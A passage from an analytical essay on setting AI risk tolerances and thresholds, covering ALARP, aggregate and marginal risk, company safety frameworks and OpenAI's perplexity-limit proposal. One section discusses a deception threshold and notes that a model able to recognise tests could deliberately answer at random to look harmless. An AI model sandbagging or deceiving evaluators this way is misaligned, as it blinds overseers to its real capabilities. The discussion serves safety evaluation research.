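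These two limits create three regions. Above 1 in 10,000, the regulator refuses the risk whatever the benefits. Below 1 in 1,000,000, it does not ask for further improvements that cost money, provided the operator maintains its precautions. In between, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means reducing it until the cost of the next measure would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose 100,000 people live near a chemical works and each has a 1 in 50,000 chance a year of being killed by it, so two deaths are expected each year. A new valve would prevent one of them and would cost £3 million a year. Even if officials valued a life saved at £2 million, the owner would probably have to fit the valve, because a cost one and a half times the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate.

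HSE later extended the approach beyond nuclear power in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, and regulators of shipping and space flight also use ALARP. Critics complain that it is vague, encourages excessive caution and holds back innovation. They are right that it is vague, since "grossly" has no fixed value. But unlike a single limit, the middle region gives an operator a reason to keep improving after it has met the upper limit.

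Limits on individual risk do not distinguish between 1,000 separate deaths and one accident that kills 1,000 people. Many regulators therefore add a limit on societal risk, which they can draw as a line on a chart of deaths against frequency. If the line allows an accident with 1,000 deaths a hundredth as often as one with 10, the expected number of deaths is the same for both. Regulators who are especially averse to disasters can draw a steeper line.

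There is little agreement on how much risk is tolerable. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of limits for accidents with 1,000 deaths. A British commission considered a probability of 1 in 10,000 a year unacceptable and 1 in 1,000,000 acceptable for the transport of dangerous substances. The Swiss environment office considered 1 in a billion a year unacceptable and 1 in 100 billion acceptable for fixed installations and tunnels. The activities and their benefits differ, but the Swiss limits are 100,000 times lower. Anyone who borrows a figure for AI from another industry will have to explain why they chose that industry.

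### How a small limit adds up

Suppose a government limits each AI model's risk of causing a disaster that kills at least 1,000 people to 1 in 1,000 per year. Thirty models are then used for ten years, each exactly at the limit. If the risks are independent, the chance of no disaster over those 300 model-years is 0.999^300, or about 74 per cent. The chance of at least one disaster is therefore about 26 per cent, even though no developer exceeded its limit.

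The government could instead start with the total risk it will tolerate and work out a limit for each model. If it will tolerate a 1 per cent chance of such a disaster in the decade from all 30 models together, the limit for each model is about 1 in 30,000 a year. With 300 models, it is about 1 in 300,000. The assumption that the models' risks are independent is doubtful, because models trained in similar ways may share a weakness that criminals can exploit in all of them at once. Disasters would then tend to happen together, so the chance of at least one in the decade would be lower than 26 per cent, but the expected number would still be 0.3.

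HSE faced this problem with nuclear reactors. It wrote that the greater risk from "the whole family of plants" is what matters, and in 1988 it suggested that one considerable accident in 10,000 years from an entire programme of modern reactors would be just tolerable. By 1992 it had concluded that it could not say how many reactors this would allow, because nobody knew how safe future designs would be and companies would propose new stations one at a time. It used a limit for each plant instead.

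AI developers release models far more often than utilities build reactors, so it matters more what unit a risk limit applies to. If the limit applies to each model, a developer receives a new allowance with every release. A limit for each company prevents this, but the total permitted risk still grows with the number of companies. Campos and colleagues define tolerance as the total risk that society will accept from AI systems, which is the right quantity in principle, but someone would have to divide that total among competitors. The total permitted risk also grows with the number of scenarios if each has its own limit. US regulators of rocket launches once had separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic gas and blast. When they replaced these with a single limit for all three, they set it at 100 in a million, about the sum of the old limits.

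### What AI lacks

Aviation and nuclear regulators can compare their limits with reasonably good estimates of risk. They have decades of records on how often valves, pumps and sensors fail, and they can combine these into an estimate for a whole plant. AI has few recorded incidents, and none of the worst kind, so assessors depend on models of how harm might occur and on expert judgement. The information they need is also split between developers, who know what their AI models can do, and governments, which hold the intelligence on who might misuse those models and which defences are weak.

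Software was a problem for these regulators long before modern AI. In 1992, HSE observed that nobody could test a computer program on every combination of inputs. It would not assume that a computer-based safety system failed less often than about once in every 10,000 times it was needed, and it expected a simpler, hard-wired system as a backup. Developers of large AI models understand much less about how their systems work than the programmers of those safety systems did, and they usually have no simple backup that does the same job.

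Human behaviour is even harder to assign probabilities to. The FAA does not currently consider it feasible to estimate the probability of errors by crew or mechanics, even though these people are trained and want the flight to go well. The risk from an AI model depends largely on people who want to cause harm and will change their methods when a safeguard stops them.

The AI field also has no settled way to add up different risks. Ziosi and colleagues found that, in their frameworks, developers mostly decide whether each risk is acceptable on its own and leave the total risk implicit. It is unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable, or whether a large reduction in one risk could make up for an increase in another.

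All of this makes it hard to tell whether a model is within a tolerance. It is much less of an obstacle to stating one, because people can decide how much risk they are willing to bear without predicting what a model will do.

### Commercial pressure and limits that become targets

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes wrote only that risk tolerance "can be defined in advance". The argument that it should be defined in advance rests on four claims. Developers under commercial pressure tend to set a looser standard if they choose it after seeing the result. A written limit makes any later loosening visible. People can specify the limit before the capability exists. And safeguards take time to build, so developers need to know early how strong those safeguards must be.

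A company might spend a year and several hundred million dollars on a model, only for its assessors to estimate a 1 in 2,000 chance of disaster each year. If the company has not already set a limit, its managers can easily find reasons to call that risk small: a rival will release a similar model next month, the safeguards will improve, and people accept worse odds when they drive. Koessler and colleagues argue that companies have strong incentives to judge a risk acceptable in hindsight, and that setting a limit beforehand can prevent this. They infer this from the incentives and do not document a case, but medical researchers guard against a similar problem. They register a trial's main outcome before they see the data, because otherwise they might pick whichever outcome looks best.

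One objection is that a company that can't change the limit may distort the risk estimate instead. If the limit is 1 in 10,000, its assessors have a reason to report 1 in 12,000. Koessler and colleagues concede this, since estimates of AI risk are uncertain enough for a company to get the figure it wants and present it as analysis. A company may also treat the limit as a target. If its model has a risk of 1 in 1,000,000, it could drop some expensive safeguards and still stay within the limit.

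ALARP addresses the second problem well because it requires developers to reduce risk even below the limit. Koessler and colleagues suggest using outside assessors for the estimates and splitting the work. One person might estimate how much a model helps an attacker plan a biological attack, another how much it helps them obtain the organism, and others how much it helps them grow, prepare and release it. Assessors who each see only one part have more difficulty steering the total. These measures will probably help, but a company that hires the assessors and combines their answers keeps a good deal of control. Koessler and colleagues accept that regulators may need to make their own estimates. The claim about commercial pressure is convincing, but it supports independent checking as much as it supports a limit.

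### Visible decisions and false precision

Campos and colleagues point out that a developer that states no risk tolerance still sets one implicitly whenever it decides which safeguards are enough, and that most outsiders cannot tell what the level is. In February 2025, the researchers knew of no AI developer that stated its tolerance explicitly as a probability and a severity.

If a company publishes its risk limit with a date, outsiders can compare the limit with the later risk estimate and the release decision, provided the company publishes the estimate too. If the limit is 1 in 10,000 and the company wants to release a model with an estimated risk of 1 in 2,000, it must either admit that the model exceeds the limit or announce a new one. It can still release the model, but it can no longer imply that the risk was always within its tolerance.

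Ziosi and colleagues, however, warn that a numerical score can hide uncertainty and create a false sense of precision, particularly when people use it to compare different kinds of risk. Suppose the plausible range for an engineered outbreak runs from 1 in 500 to 1 in 500,000 a year. A best guess of 1 in 15,000 would fall within a limit of 1 in 10,000, but that would mean almost nothing, because the true risk could plausibly be 20 times the limit. A meeting of experts convened by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) concluded that the error bars for some AI risks are unacceptably large, and recommended systematically modelling scenarios or sources of risk in those cases instead.

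This objection is strong against relying on the estimate, but weaker against having a limit. A limit is still useful when estimates are unreliable, but regulators also need checks that don't depend on those estimates. The FAA uses several. It treats meeting its numerical guideline as some evidence of safety, but not necessarily enough. It also rejects designs in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, with narrow exceptions. It sets no probability for evacuation equipment, because the probabilities depend on too many circumstances to calculate, and instead requires particular design features or reliability tests. In 1988, HSE estimated the chance of an uncontrolled release from a reactor at about 1 in 1,000,000 a year, then widened this to anything up to 1 in 100,000 to allow for human error and other factors it could not calculate.

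Because AI risk estimates are poor, Koessler and colleagues conclude that limits on risk should, for now, inform decisions but not determine them. This is a sensible response to bad data, but it weakens the case for fixing the limit in advance, because a developer that may set the limit aside can still reason its way past it. One of their suggestions partly solves this problem. Crossing the limit could require the company to notify its board or the regulator, who might have a veto, or to run more tests. The company would then have to explain itself to somebody, even if the limit did not automatically stop the release.

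### Unknown risks and unknown benefits

A government can set a tolerance for a danger that nobody has seen, because the tolerance applies to the harm, whatever its cause. HSE's limit of 1 in 10,000 a year applied to any large plant in any industry, including plants that nobody had yet designed. Similarly, a government can decide what chance of 1,000 deaths it will tolerate without knowing whether a future model would cause them through a virus, a poisoned water supply or a failed power grid. But Koessler and colleagues note that when AI worsens an existing problem such as cyberattack, somebody has to estimate the present level of harm before setting a limit on the increase.

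The list of harms may still be incomplete. A developer that limits deaths and financial losses may discover that its model damages something else, as the dispute over persuasion suggests. Campos and colleagues recommend open-ended testing, in which testers look for dangers outside the known categories. They give the example of models that can read very long documents. Such a model might help with a biological weapon by using papers that the user supplies, even if it learned nothing dangerous in training. A developer that finds a new route to a known harm, as in this example, must revise its risk estimate and perhaps its tests, but it needs a new tolerance only if it finds a new kind of harm.

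Unknown benefits are a more serious difficulty. If people tolerate a risk for the sake of a benefit, as HSE's definition implies, they can hardly decide how much risk to tolerate without knowing what they will gain. A limit that looks prudent today might block a model that would speed up drug discovery and save many more lives than it endangers.

Regulators in other industries have used three main ways to account for benefits when setting risk tolerance. Some look at the risks people already accept in daily life, some copy the limits of industries with comparable benefits, and a few formally analyse costs and benefits. The maritime industry, for example, used company revenue as its measure of benefit, calculated aviation's revenue per death, and applied the same ratio to ships. Measuring AI's benefits by revenue would leave out much of the value of scientific discoveries, which may bring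 the developer little income. Participants at the Oxford Martin meeting agreed that developers and governments should consider benefits alongside risks, but found that they need better measurements to compare the two effectively.

The reply is that benefits should be considered when the limit is set. A government that expects large benefits can choose a looser limit. It can also set two limits, weighing costs and benefits for risks that fall between them but deliberately excluding them for risks above the upper one. HSE used the example of a dam, which endangers the people living below it while people further away share the benefits. A large total gain does not settle whether the people below the dam should bear the danger. Freese (2026) argues in *The Threshold Problem* that deciding what risk other people must live with is a political matter, however mathematical the threshold looks.

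There is also a practical reason to consider benefits early. Just before a release, the best-informed account of the benefits usually comes from the company that hopes to sell the model. An estimate made a year earlier will be cruder, but fewer people will have a financial stake in it. On balance, the objection is a reason to avoid a single strict limit that nobody can revise, but a much weaker reason to leave the whole question open until the model is finished.

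### Time to build safeguards

Suppose a developer needs nine months to secure its servers against theft and train a team that can detect misuse, but only four months to train its next model. If it waits for the test results before deciding how much protection it needs, it will have to hold back a finished model or release it without the protection. The prospect of a delay adds to the pressure to call the risk acceptable.

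Campos and colleagues propose doing most of the work before the final training run. The developer can set its tolerance, work out how harm might occur, choose the signals it will measure and predict which safeguards it will need. Once the model is trained, the developer only has to take the measurements and look for dangers it missed. It needs the tolerance before training because the tolerance determines how strong the safeguards must be. If the limit is 1 in 100, as in the invented ransomware example, and the developer expects its unprotected model to carry a risk of 1 in 5, the safeguards have to remove 95 per cent of that risk.

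However, early plans can go out of date. Attackers may change their methods, or the model may turn out to be dangerous in a way that the safeguards do not address. A developer that has committed to a particular filter may keep paying for it after it has stopped being useful. Ziosi and colleagues describe a tension between setting objectives at the start and revising them throughout, and ask when an organisation can be confident that it knows enough to set them.

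But a tolerance sets a limit on risk without specifying how to meet it. Koessler and colleagues count this flexibility as an advantage, since a regulator need not prescribe safeguards that may soon be obsolete. The developer can replace the filter with something better and keep the same limit. It might still waste some of its preparation, but that is usually a smaller loss than having nothing ready when a dangerous capability appears.

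### When a limit may change

No risk limit should be permanent, and a rule against all revision would encourage developers to set very loose limits. But it is hard to tell a justified revision from one that merely changes the limit to fit the assessment result.

Most of what a developer learns about a model, such as a better test score or evidence that a safeguard works, should change the risk estimate but not the tolerance. A change in the tolerance needs a reason that would hold whether the latest model had passed or failed. For example, people may come to regard a harm as worse than they had thought, the benefits may become clearer, or many more models may come to share the same total risk tolerance.

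HSE's 1992 revision is a good example. The regulator had published its first limits in 1988 and invited comments, and a public inquiry into a proposed station at Hinkley Point had examined them closely. HSE updated them when no pending application depended on the result and, as it noted, nobody was about to propose a new design. It kept the general limit of 1 in 10,000 a year and adopted a benchmark ten times stricter for new nuclear stations, explaining that new stations could broadly achieve it. Not every change made the limits stricter, since HSE also dropped its overall figure for a programme of reactors, but it gave its reasons.

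Suppose a developer has a risk limit of 1 in 10,000, and its new model has an estimated risk of 1 in 6,000. Three weeks before the launch, the developer raises the limit to 1 in 5,000, citing the model's benefits to medicine. The benefits may be real, but the developer could have considered them earlier, and the new limit is just loose enough to allow the launch. An outsider might ask whether the developer would have tightened the limit if the benefits had proved disappointing, and whether it would accept the same argument from a competitor.

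A developer could remove much of the doubt by judging each model by the limit in force when training began and applying any looser limit only from the next model onwards. A stricter limit can take effect at once, because waiting would expose people to a risk the developer now considers intolerable. If there is an urgent case for releasing a model that exceeds the limit, such as defending hospitals against an ongoing attack, the developer can ask its board or a regulator for an exception and publish the reasons, leaving the limit in place for the next model.

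## Kinds of threshold: risk, capability and comparison with a baseline

A developer that has set a risk tolerance still has to decide what to check before each release. It could estimate the risk, test what the model can do, or measure the computing used to train it. Each choice leads to a different kind of threshold.

A *risk threshold* limits the likelihood and severity of harm directly. In a template from Koessler and colleagues, the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to cause a given amount of damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. Estimating that likelihood requires accounting for everything that affects the harm, including the number and skill of the criminals and how well their victims protect themselves. A risk threshold is therefore relevant to what people care about, but hard to check.

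A *capability threshold* is a level of ability at which the developer has to add safeguards, such as being able to break into a well-defended company network without human help. Testers can check for this ability in a laboratory, but the result doesn't account for anything outside the model. Suppose a developer gives one copy of a model to 50 vetted hospitals and puts another on the internet for anyone to download. Both copies fall on the same side of any capability threshold, although the public one is more dangerous. Ziosi and colleagues add that capability thresholds are poorly suited to harms that performance alone does not reveal, such as violations of fundamental rights. For example, a model that screens job applicants can treat them unfairly however capable it is.

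A *compute threshold* is a limit on the number of calculations used in training. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as posing systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Its developer must test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A 2023 US executive order set the threshold at 10^26 and required developers to notify the government and report safety test results. The government rescinded the order in January 2025.

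A developer can easily measure training compute and can forecast it before there is a finished model to test. But compute is only loosely related to danger, since a weather model and a model trained on virology papers could use the same amount. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, also point out that severe risks do not always require a large training run. Somebody can download an existing model and cheaply fine-tune it, which means training it further on a small, specialised dataset. Koessler and colleagues would therefore use compute only as a filter to pick out models that need a closer look.

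### Using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds

Koessler and colleagues' main argument for risk thresholds is that such thresholds concern harm to society. A developer who relies on a proxy for harm, such as capability, might spend months restricting a capability that turns out to be harmless.

Risk thresholds also allow comparisons between domains. A developer that sets one capability threshold for cyberattack and another for biological weapons could easily allow ten times as much expected harm in one domain as in the other without noticing. With a common unit, such as expected deaths, it can set both limits at the same level and divide its safety budget accordingly. The researchers concede that risk estimates would bring this benefit even without a limit, but they think a limit makes it more likely that somebody will act on the estimates.

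The main argument for capability thresholds is that estimates of AI risk are still unreliable, while tests of capability are much less uncertain. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds. The developer or regulator first decides how much risk is acceptable. Analysts then work out how a model's capabilities could lead to harm, and find the level of capability at which the risk would exceed that limit unless the developer added safeguards. That level becomes the capability threshold, which the developer then mainly relies on.

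The ransomware example shows why this may work even with poor estimates. Suppose a government will accept a rise of one percentage point in the yearly chance that criminals cause small firms more than $500 million in extra losses. Analysts estimate that a model that writes convincing scam emails adds 0.1 points, a model that also finds weak spots in a firm's network adds 0.3, and a model that can carry out the whole attack alone adds 5. The capability threshold then belongs between finding weak spots and carrying out the attack alone. It would still belong there if every estimate were wrong by a factor of three, because 0.3 would become at most 0.9 and 5 would become at least about 1.7. The developer can therefore use these rough estimates to choose what to test for, though not to decide whether a model with an estimated risk of 0.8 points is safe enough.

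When Koessler and colleagues wrote in 2024, companies mostly considered whether a capability *could* lead to large-scale harm, and paid less attention to how likely the harm was. The researchers warned that neglecting likelihood can make a threshold too strict, because attackers may have no access to the model or society may have strengthened its defences. They also wanted developers to keep comparing direct estimates of risk with the risk threshold, in case a capability threshold was set wrongly or had become outdated.

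Later work has left this judgement mostly intact. Raman and colleagues agree that estimates for rare disasters may give a very broad range rather than a clear threshold, and recommend using several criteria together. In 2026, Ziosi and colleagues described newer methods, such as numerical risk tiers and scenario-based risk models. These would tie capability thresholds more closely to harm, as Koessler and colleagues wanted, but would not replace those thresholds.

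Companies have largely skipped deciding how much risk is acceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores frameworks on whether they express the company's risk tolerance at least partly in numbers, as scenarios with probabilities. OpenAI's framework scored 10 per cent on this criterion because its limits are vague and have no probabilities. A capability threshold that isn't based on a risk threshold may still be sensible, but nobody can show that it keeps risk at an acceptable level.

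### How companies word their capability thresholds

OpenAI has two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in each of its tracked categories. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes the definition of High as "capabilities that significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm" and of Critical as "capabilities that present a meaningful risk of a qualitatively new threat vector". A risk vector or threat vector is a route by which harm could occur.

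The only numbers are in OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which specifies how bad the harm must be but not how probable. Suppose a model raises the yearly chance of an attack that kills thousands from 1 in 1,000 to 1.5 in 1,000. The wording would allow one assessor to call this increase significant because the chance has risen by half, and another to disagree because it has risen by only 0.05 percentage points.

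"Qualitatively new" is no easier to apply. A model that invents a method of attack unknown to any human expert would surely qualify. But a model might carry out a familiar attack on 10,000 companies in one night, at almost no cost. Nobody could have done that before, and reasonable people could disagree about whether it is a new threat or a much larger old one.

OpenAI reduces the uncertainty somewhat with "indicative thresholds", scores it sets in advance for the tests it can run at scale. A model that reaches one of these scores may have reached High or Critical, but somebody still has to decide whether it has. In 2026 OpenAI had to make that decision about the cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra.

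In the versions of their frameworks that Raman and colleagues reviewed at the start of 2025, Anthropic and Google DeepMind both considered whether a model could help people without expert training obtain and use a weapon of mass destruction. Google DeepMind, which called its limits critical capability levels, considered help to experts separately and described only biological attacks. This wording is more concrete than OpenAI's because testers can recruit non-experts and see how far they get, but it doesn't specify how much help is too much.

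Anthropic had also tried to quantify that help. A model reached its "yellow line" if it improved the accuracy of an attack plan by 25 percentage points, and its "red line" if it brought a non-expert up to the level of a human expert. Anthropic described the red line as a *substantial* lowering of barriers, but Raman and colleagues call the same effect *severe* and use "substantial" for roughly the yellow line. Two companies could therefore both promise to stop before a "substantial" increase in risk, yet one could release a model that the other would hold back.

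### The numbers proposed by Raman and colleagues

Raman and colleagues, who work at a cybersecurity research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, tried to replace some of these adjectives with numbers. They aimed for thresholds that are "good, not perfect", and set them below the level they consider severe in order to leave a margin of safety. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, they would call a model's risk intolerable if, at any stage of an attack, the model has one of these effects:

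- It raises an attacker's chance of success by at least 25 percentage points.
- It raises the accuracy, completeness or another important quality of an attack plan by at least 25 points on a scale of 0 to 100.
- It takes a non-expert at least halfway to the level of a human expert, provided that this is a rise of at least 10 points.

Suppose non-experts score 20 out of 100 on a planning exercise and experts score 60. A model that raises the non-experts' score to 40 crosses the threshold, because it closes half the gap and the rise of 20 points exceeds the 10-point minimum. If the non-experts had started at 50 and the experts had scored 64, closing half the gap would take a rise of only seven points, which is too small to count. The minimum is there because developers should run tests that can detect small effects, and they may stop doing so if every detectable effect makes a model intolerable.

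The numbers make it much easier to check whether a model has crossed a threshold, but they produce odd results. A model that raises an attacker's chance of success from 1 to 25 per cent stays within the limit, because the rise is only 24 points, even though success has become 25 times as likely. Small effects can also combine. If an attack has four stages and a model raises the chance of completing each from 50 to 70 per cent, each stage stays within the limit. But the chance of completing all four rises from about 6 to 24 per cent, assuming the stages are independent. Raman and colleagues advise assessors to consider how different capabilities interact, but a separate limit for each stage cannot account for this.

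A 25-point rise also doesn't correspond to a fixed level of risk. It means one more successful attack every two years if two groups attempt such an attack every year, but one more every 200 years if one group tries every 50 years. The researchers chose the figure partly because it matched Anthropic's yellow line, and did not derive it from a stated tolerance. They preferred a cautious proxy because there were no reliable estimates of the risk.

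They also propose a threshold for deception, under which a model's risk is intolerable if the model can "substantially and persistently" deceive its evaluators about its capabilities or safety. Since nobody can yet detect such deception reliably, they suggest testing whether the model can distinguish a test from real use, an ability that such deception requires. A model without this ability would be right about half the time by guessing. They would treat a score of 60 per cent as intolerable unless there is strong evidence that the model is aligned.

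Raman and colleagues rightly call this number preliminary. On a test with only 50 questions, a model guessing at random would score 60 per cent or more about one time in ten. A more serious problem, which they acknowledge, is that a model able to recognise tests could recognise this one and deliberately answer at random. It would then score about 50 per cent and appear harmless.

For discrimination, the researchers mention a simpler measure, the ratio between the outcomes of different groups, and suggest that a ratio between 0.8 and 1.2 usually indicates little disparity. If a bank's model approves 60 per cent of applicants from one group and 45 per cent from another, the ratio is 0.75, which is outside that range. They warn that the ratio means little unless assessors also examine people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once. In other domains, they give only a template with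 the numbers left blank. The threshold for loss of control, for example, might be a certain percentage increase in the speed of AI research, paired with a certain increase in the likelihood of losing control.

### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Many of these thresholds concern marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to a chosen baseline. If criminals using a model carry out 1,000 attacks in a year, but would have carried out 800 without it, the model's marginal effect is 200 attacks. Koessler and colleagues generally prefer this measure where AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattack. They would express the increase in absolute terms, because a 5 per cent rise in fatal heart attacks would be a disaster, while the same rise in fatal shark attacks would add less than one death in most years.

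Developers disagree on what to compare a model with. Ziosi and colleagues found comparisons with human performance, earlier states of the world, a company's own previous model and competitors' models. The baseline for OpenAI's "net new" criterion is the tools available in about 2021, while the baseline in Anthropic's October 2024 policy is information on the web in about 2023. Raman and colleagues think web searches are a suitable baseline for attackers with little skill, but would use specialist textbooks and technical documents for attackers who are already well trained.

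The choice can decide whether a model passes. In an invented example, a company plans to release a model that criminals would use to cause small firms $700 million in ransomware losses a year. The company will accept an increase in losses of up to $100 million.

| Best help criminals would otherwise have | Yearly losses without the new model | Increase | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools of 2021, with no frontier AI | $400 million | $300 million | No |
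| Today's search engines and hacking tools | $500 million | $200 million | No |
| The company's previous model | $650 million | $50 million | Yes |
| A rival's newest model | $690 million | $10 million | Yes |

The new model is the same in every row. A company that can choose its baseline after seeing these figures can approve almost any model, so it needs to fix the baseline in advance, for the same reasons it needs to fix a tolerance in advance.

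There is a good case for measuring marginal risk. If criminals can already get equally useful help from a rival's model, a company that withholds its own prevents almost no crime but deprives its customers of the benefits, including firms that would have used the model to find weaknesses in their own networks. The measure also fits a common idea of responsibility, which lawyers call the "but-for" test, that depends on whether the harm would have happened without the model.

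Marginal risk is also easier to measure than total risk. Researchers can have two groups of volunteers plan a mock attack, one using only the internet and the other using the internet and the model, and ask experts to rate the plans. The difference in ratings shows how much the model helps, at least in the laboratory. To estimate the total risk, researchers would also need to know how many criminals exist and what they intend to do.

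### How small increases add up

Risk can build up when each release becomes the baseline for the next. Suppose that criminals using a company's AI cost small firms $100 million a year, and that the company allows each new model to raise expected annual losses by at most 10 per cent above the previous model's level. A model that adds the full 10 per cent still passes its assessment. If every model does so, expected losses rise to $110 million after one release, $121 million after two and about $259 million after ten (1.1^10 times the starting figure).

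If the company had compared every model with the original $100 million, it would have had to add safeguards at the second release. An absolute limit of $10 million per release would slow the growth, but the losses would still reach $200 million after ten releases. If five companies each release two models a year, and each compares its model with the best one on the market, they can make all ten releases within 12 months.

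Ziosi and colleagues report a warning that moving baselines could create a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which total risk across the industry rises unnoticed. Raman and colleagues call the same process a slippery slope. They think it is especially dangerous for models that people can download, because a company cannot recall copies from thousands of private computers the way it can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers. Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies include the models they *expect* from rivals in the baseline, each company could behave recklessly partly because it believes the others will.

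European transport regulation offers a precedent for comparing a new system with existing ones. The principle, known in the railway industry by the French abbreviation GAMAB ("overall at least as good"), requires a new system to introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. It differs from the developers' approach in two ways, so it supports that approach less than it seems to. First, GAMAB allows no increase in risk, so risk could not grow by 10 per cent with each of ten successive systems. Second, a new signalling system usually replaces an old one, whereas a new AI model joins those already in use, and criminals can choose whichever suits them best.

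The argument for judging models by their marginal risk is therefore convincing for one release but not for a long series, because each company can truthfully report that its model adds little while the total risk keeps rising. A reasonable compromise would be to judge whether a risk is acceptable against a fixed and dated baseline, and to use comparisons with rivals only to estimate how much harm a company would prevent by not releasing its model. Somebody would also have to track the total risk across companies.

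A fixed baseline gets harder to use as it ages. Researchers in 2026 cannot easily give volunteers the internet of 2023, because search results and web pages now contain a lot of AI-written text. They would have to rely on archived pages or older studies, and their estimates would become less certain each year. A fixed baseline is still better than one that keeps changing, even if the comparison is less accurate.

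### OpenAI's proposal for a shared limit

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a different kind of threshold, based on a general measure of a model's ability. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, dated 30 November, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and their colleagues argued that people must keep control over their own future, and that this is a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

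The details of the measure come from a post that OpenAI's chief scientist had published eight days earlier. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare their models by *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. A language model reads a passage one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and gives a probability to each possible next token. If it gave probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on to the N tokens that actually came next, then

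log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

and perplexity is e raised to that power. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2 and a log-perplexity of about 0.69. Lower values mean better predictions.

The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that OpenAI measured a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. OpenAI saw what Pachocki called transformative capabilities in cybersecurity and mathematics once log-perplexity fell below 0.8, and a model at about 0.76 began to resolve open mathematical problems. He expects more such capabilities between about 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be, and he warns that developers may not be testing for them.

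Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and commit not to cross them until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* reports that Altman backed the proposal. But International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) points out that the proposal does not settle what the milestone would be, how to measure it or who would verify it.

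Even the measurement is hard to standardise across companies. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) objects that companies divide text into tokens differently, and that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, so that the logarithms in the formula add up to −100 for both. If one company splits the passage into 125 tokens and the other into 150, their models score 0.80 and 0.67, and the second appears to have passed through the whole of Pachocki's window. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would correct this, but the companies would still need to use the same text. OpenAI took its figures from its internal code, which rivals do not have and which may be a better guide to skill in programming than in virology.

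Pachocki listed some of the weaknesses himself, according to Mint's *Explained*. Perplexity does not correspond directly to any task that people care about, and nobody knows the lowest value a model could reach. It also misses improvements that come after the initial training on text, such as teaching a model to reason step by step. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, although GPT-5.2 could do far more. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training. A company that had reached an agreed limit on perplexity could therefore use those stages to build a much more capable model without crossing the limit.

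A perplexity limit has one advantage over capability thresholds, which cover only the dangers that somebody has already thought to test for. If new abilities tend to appear as prediction improves, a limit on perplexity could make developers pause and investigate before they know which dangers to test for. It should also give better warning than a compute limit, because a more efficient training method can produce a stronger model from the same amount of computing. Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, called perplexity a natural metric to build limits around.

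But we can infer almost nothing from a perplexity of 0.69 about what harm a model could cause, to whom, or how likely that harm is. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which value. Reaching the proposed milestone would not establish that the risk was tolerable either. Better monitoring could help a company notice that its model is deceiving it or that a customer is planning an attack, but it would not help much if thieves copied the model and ran it on their own machines.

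The measure is therefore closest to a compute threshold, and it would probably work best in the same role, as a signal that a model needs closer examination. When a model neared 0.70, for instance, its developer could pause to run a wider set of capability tests and let outsiders look for unexpected abilities. The developer would still need to work out separately how those abilities could lead to harm before comparing the model with any risk tolerance.

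## Using example scenarios to connect test results with tolerance

A test shows what a model can do, while a tolerance is a limit on the harm people will accept. To connect the two, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes suggested example scenarios in which the tolerance "would be met". That phrase could describe a risk that is still acceptable or one that has just become too high, and an assessor needs examples of both.

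### An example on each side of the limit

Suppose a government decides that an AI model may add at most $25 million a year to what small firms lose to ransomware. A developer then publishes one example of a model over the limit, which carries out whole attacks alone and makes losses ten times as high. That model is clearly unacceptable, but the example is little use for judging a model that helps with half of an attack. The developer can also easily promise not to release a model like the one in the example, because it may never build anything so dangerous. A single example of an acceptable model, such as one that only corrects the spelling in scam emails, doesn't show how much more help would be too much.

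With one acceptable example and one unacceptable example, the developer knows that the limit lies between them. It can narrow the gap with pairs of examples that differ in only one respect. For instance, if the developer would accept a model that writes scam emails but not one that can also choose the victims, testers know to check how well a new model chooses victims.

The Seoul commitments asked companies only for examples of intolerable risk. Examples of tolerable risk are worth publishing too, because they let outsiders object that a developer accepts too much risk, or that it plans restrictions for a model that doesn't need them.

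### How to build a scenario

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) divides risk modelling into two parts. Scenario building sets out plausible starting events and the steps that lead from them to harm. Risk estimation attaches a likelihood and a severity to each step.

An assessor can work through a scenario in either direction. A fault tree starts with the harm, such as a firm losing its files, and works back to everything that must have gone wrong. An event tree starts with the first event, such as a criminal finding a weak password, and follows what could happen next. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the first large-scale use of both methods to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 study of reactor safety.

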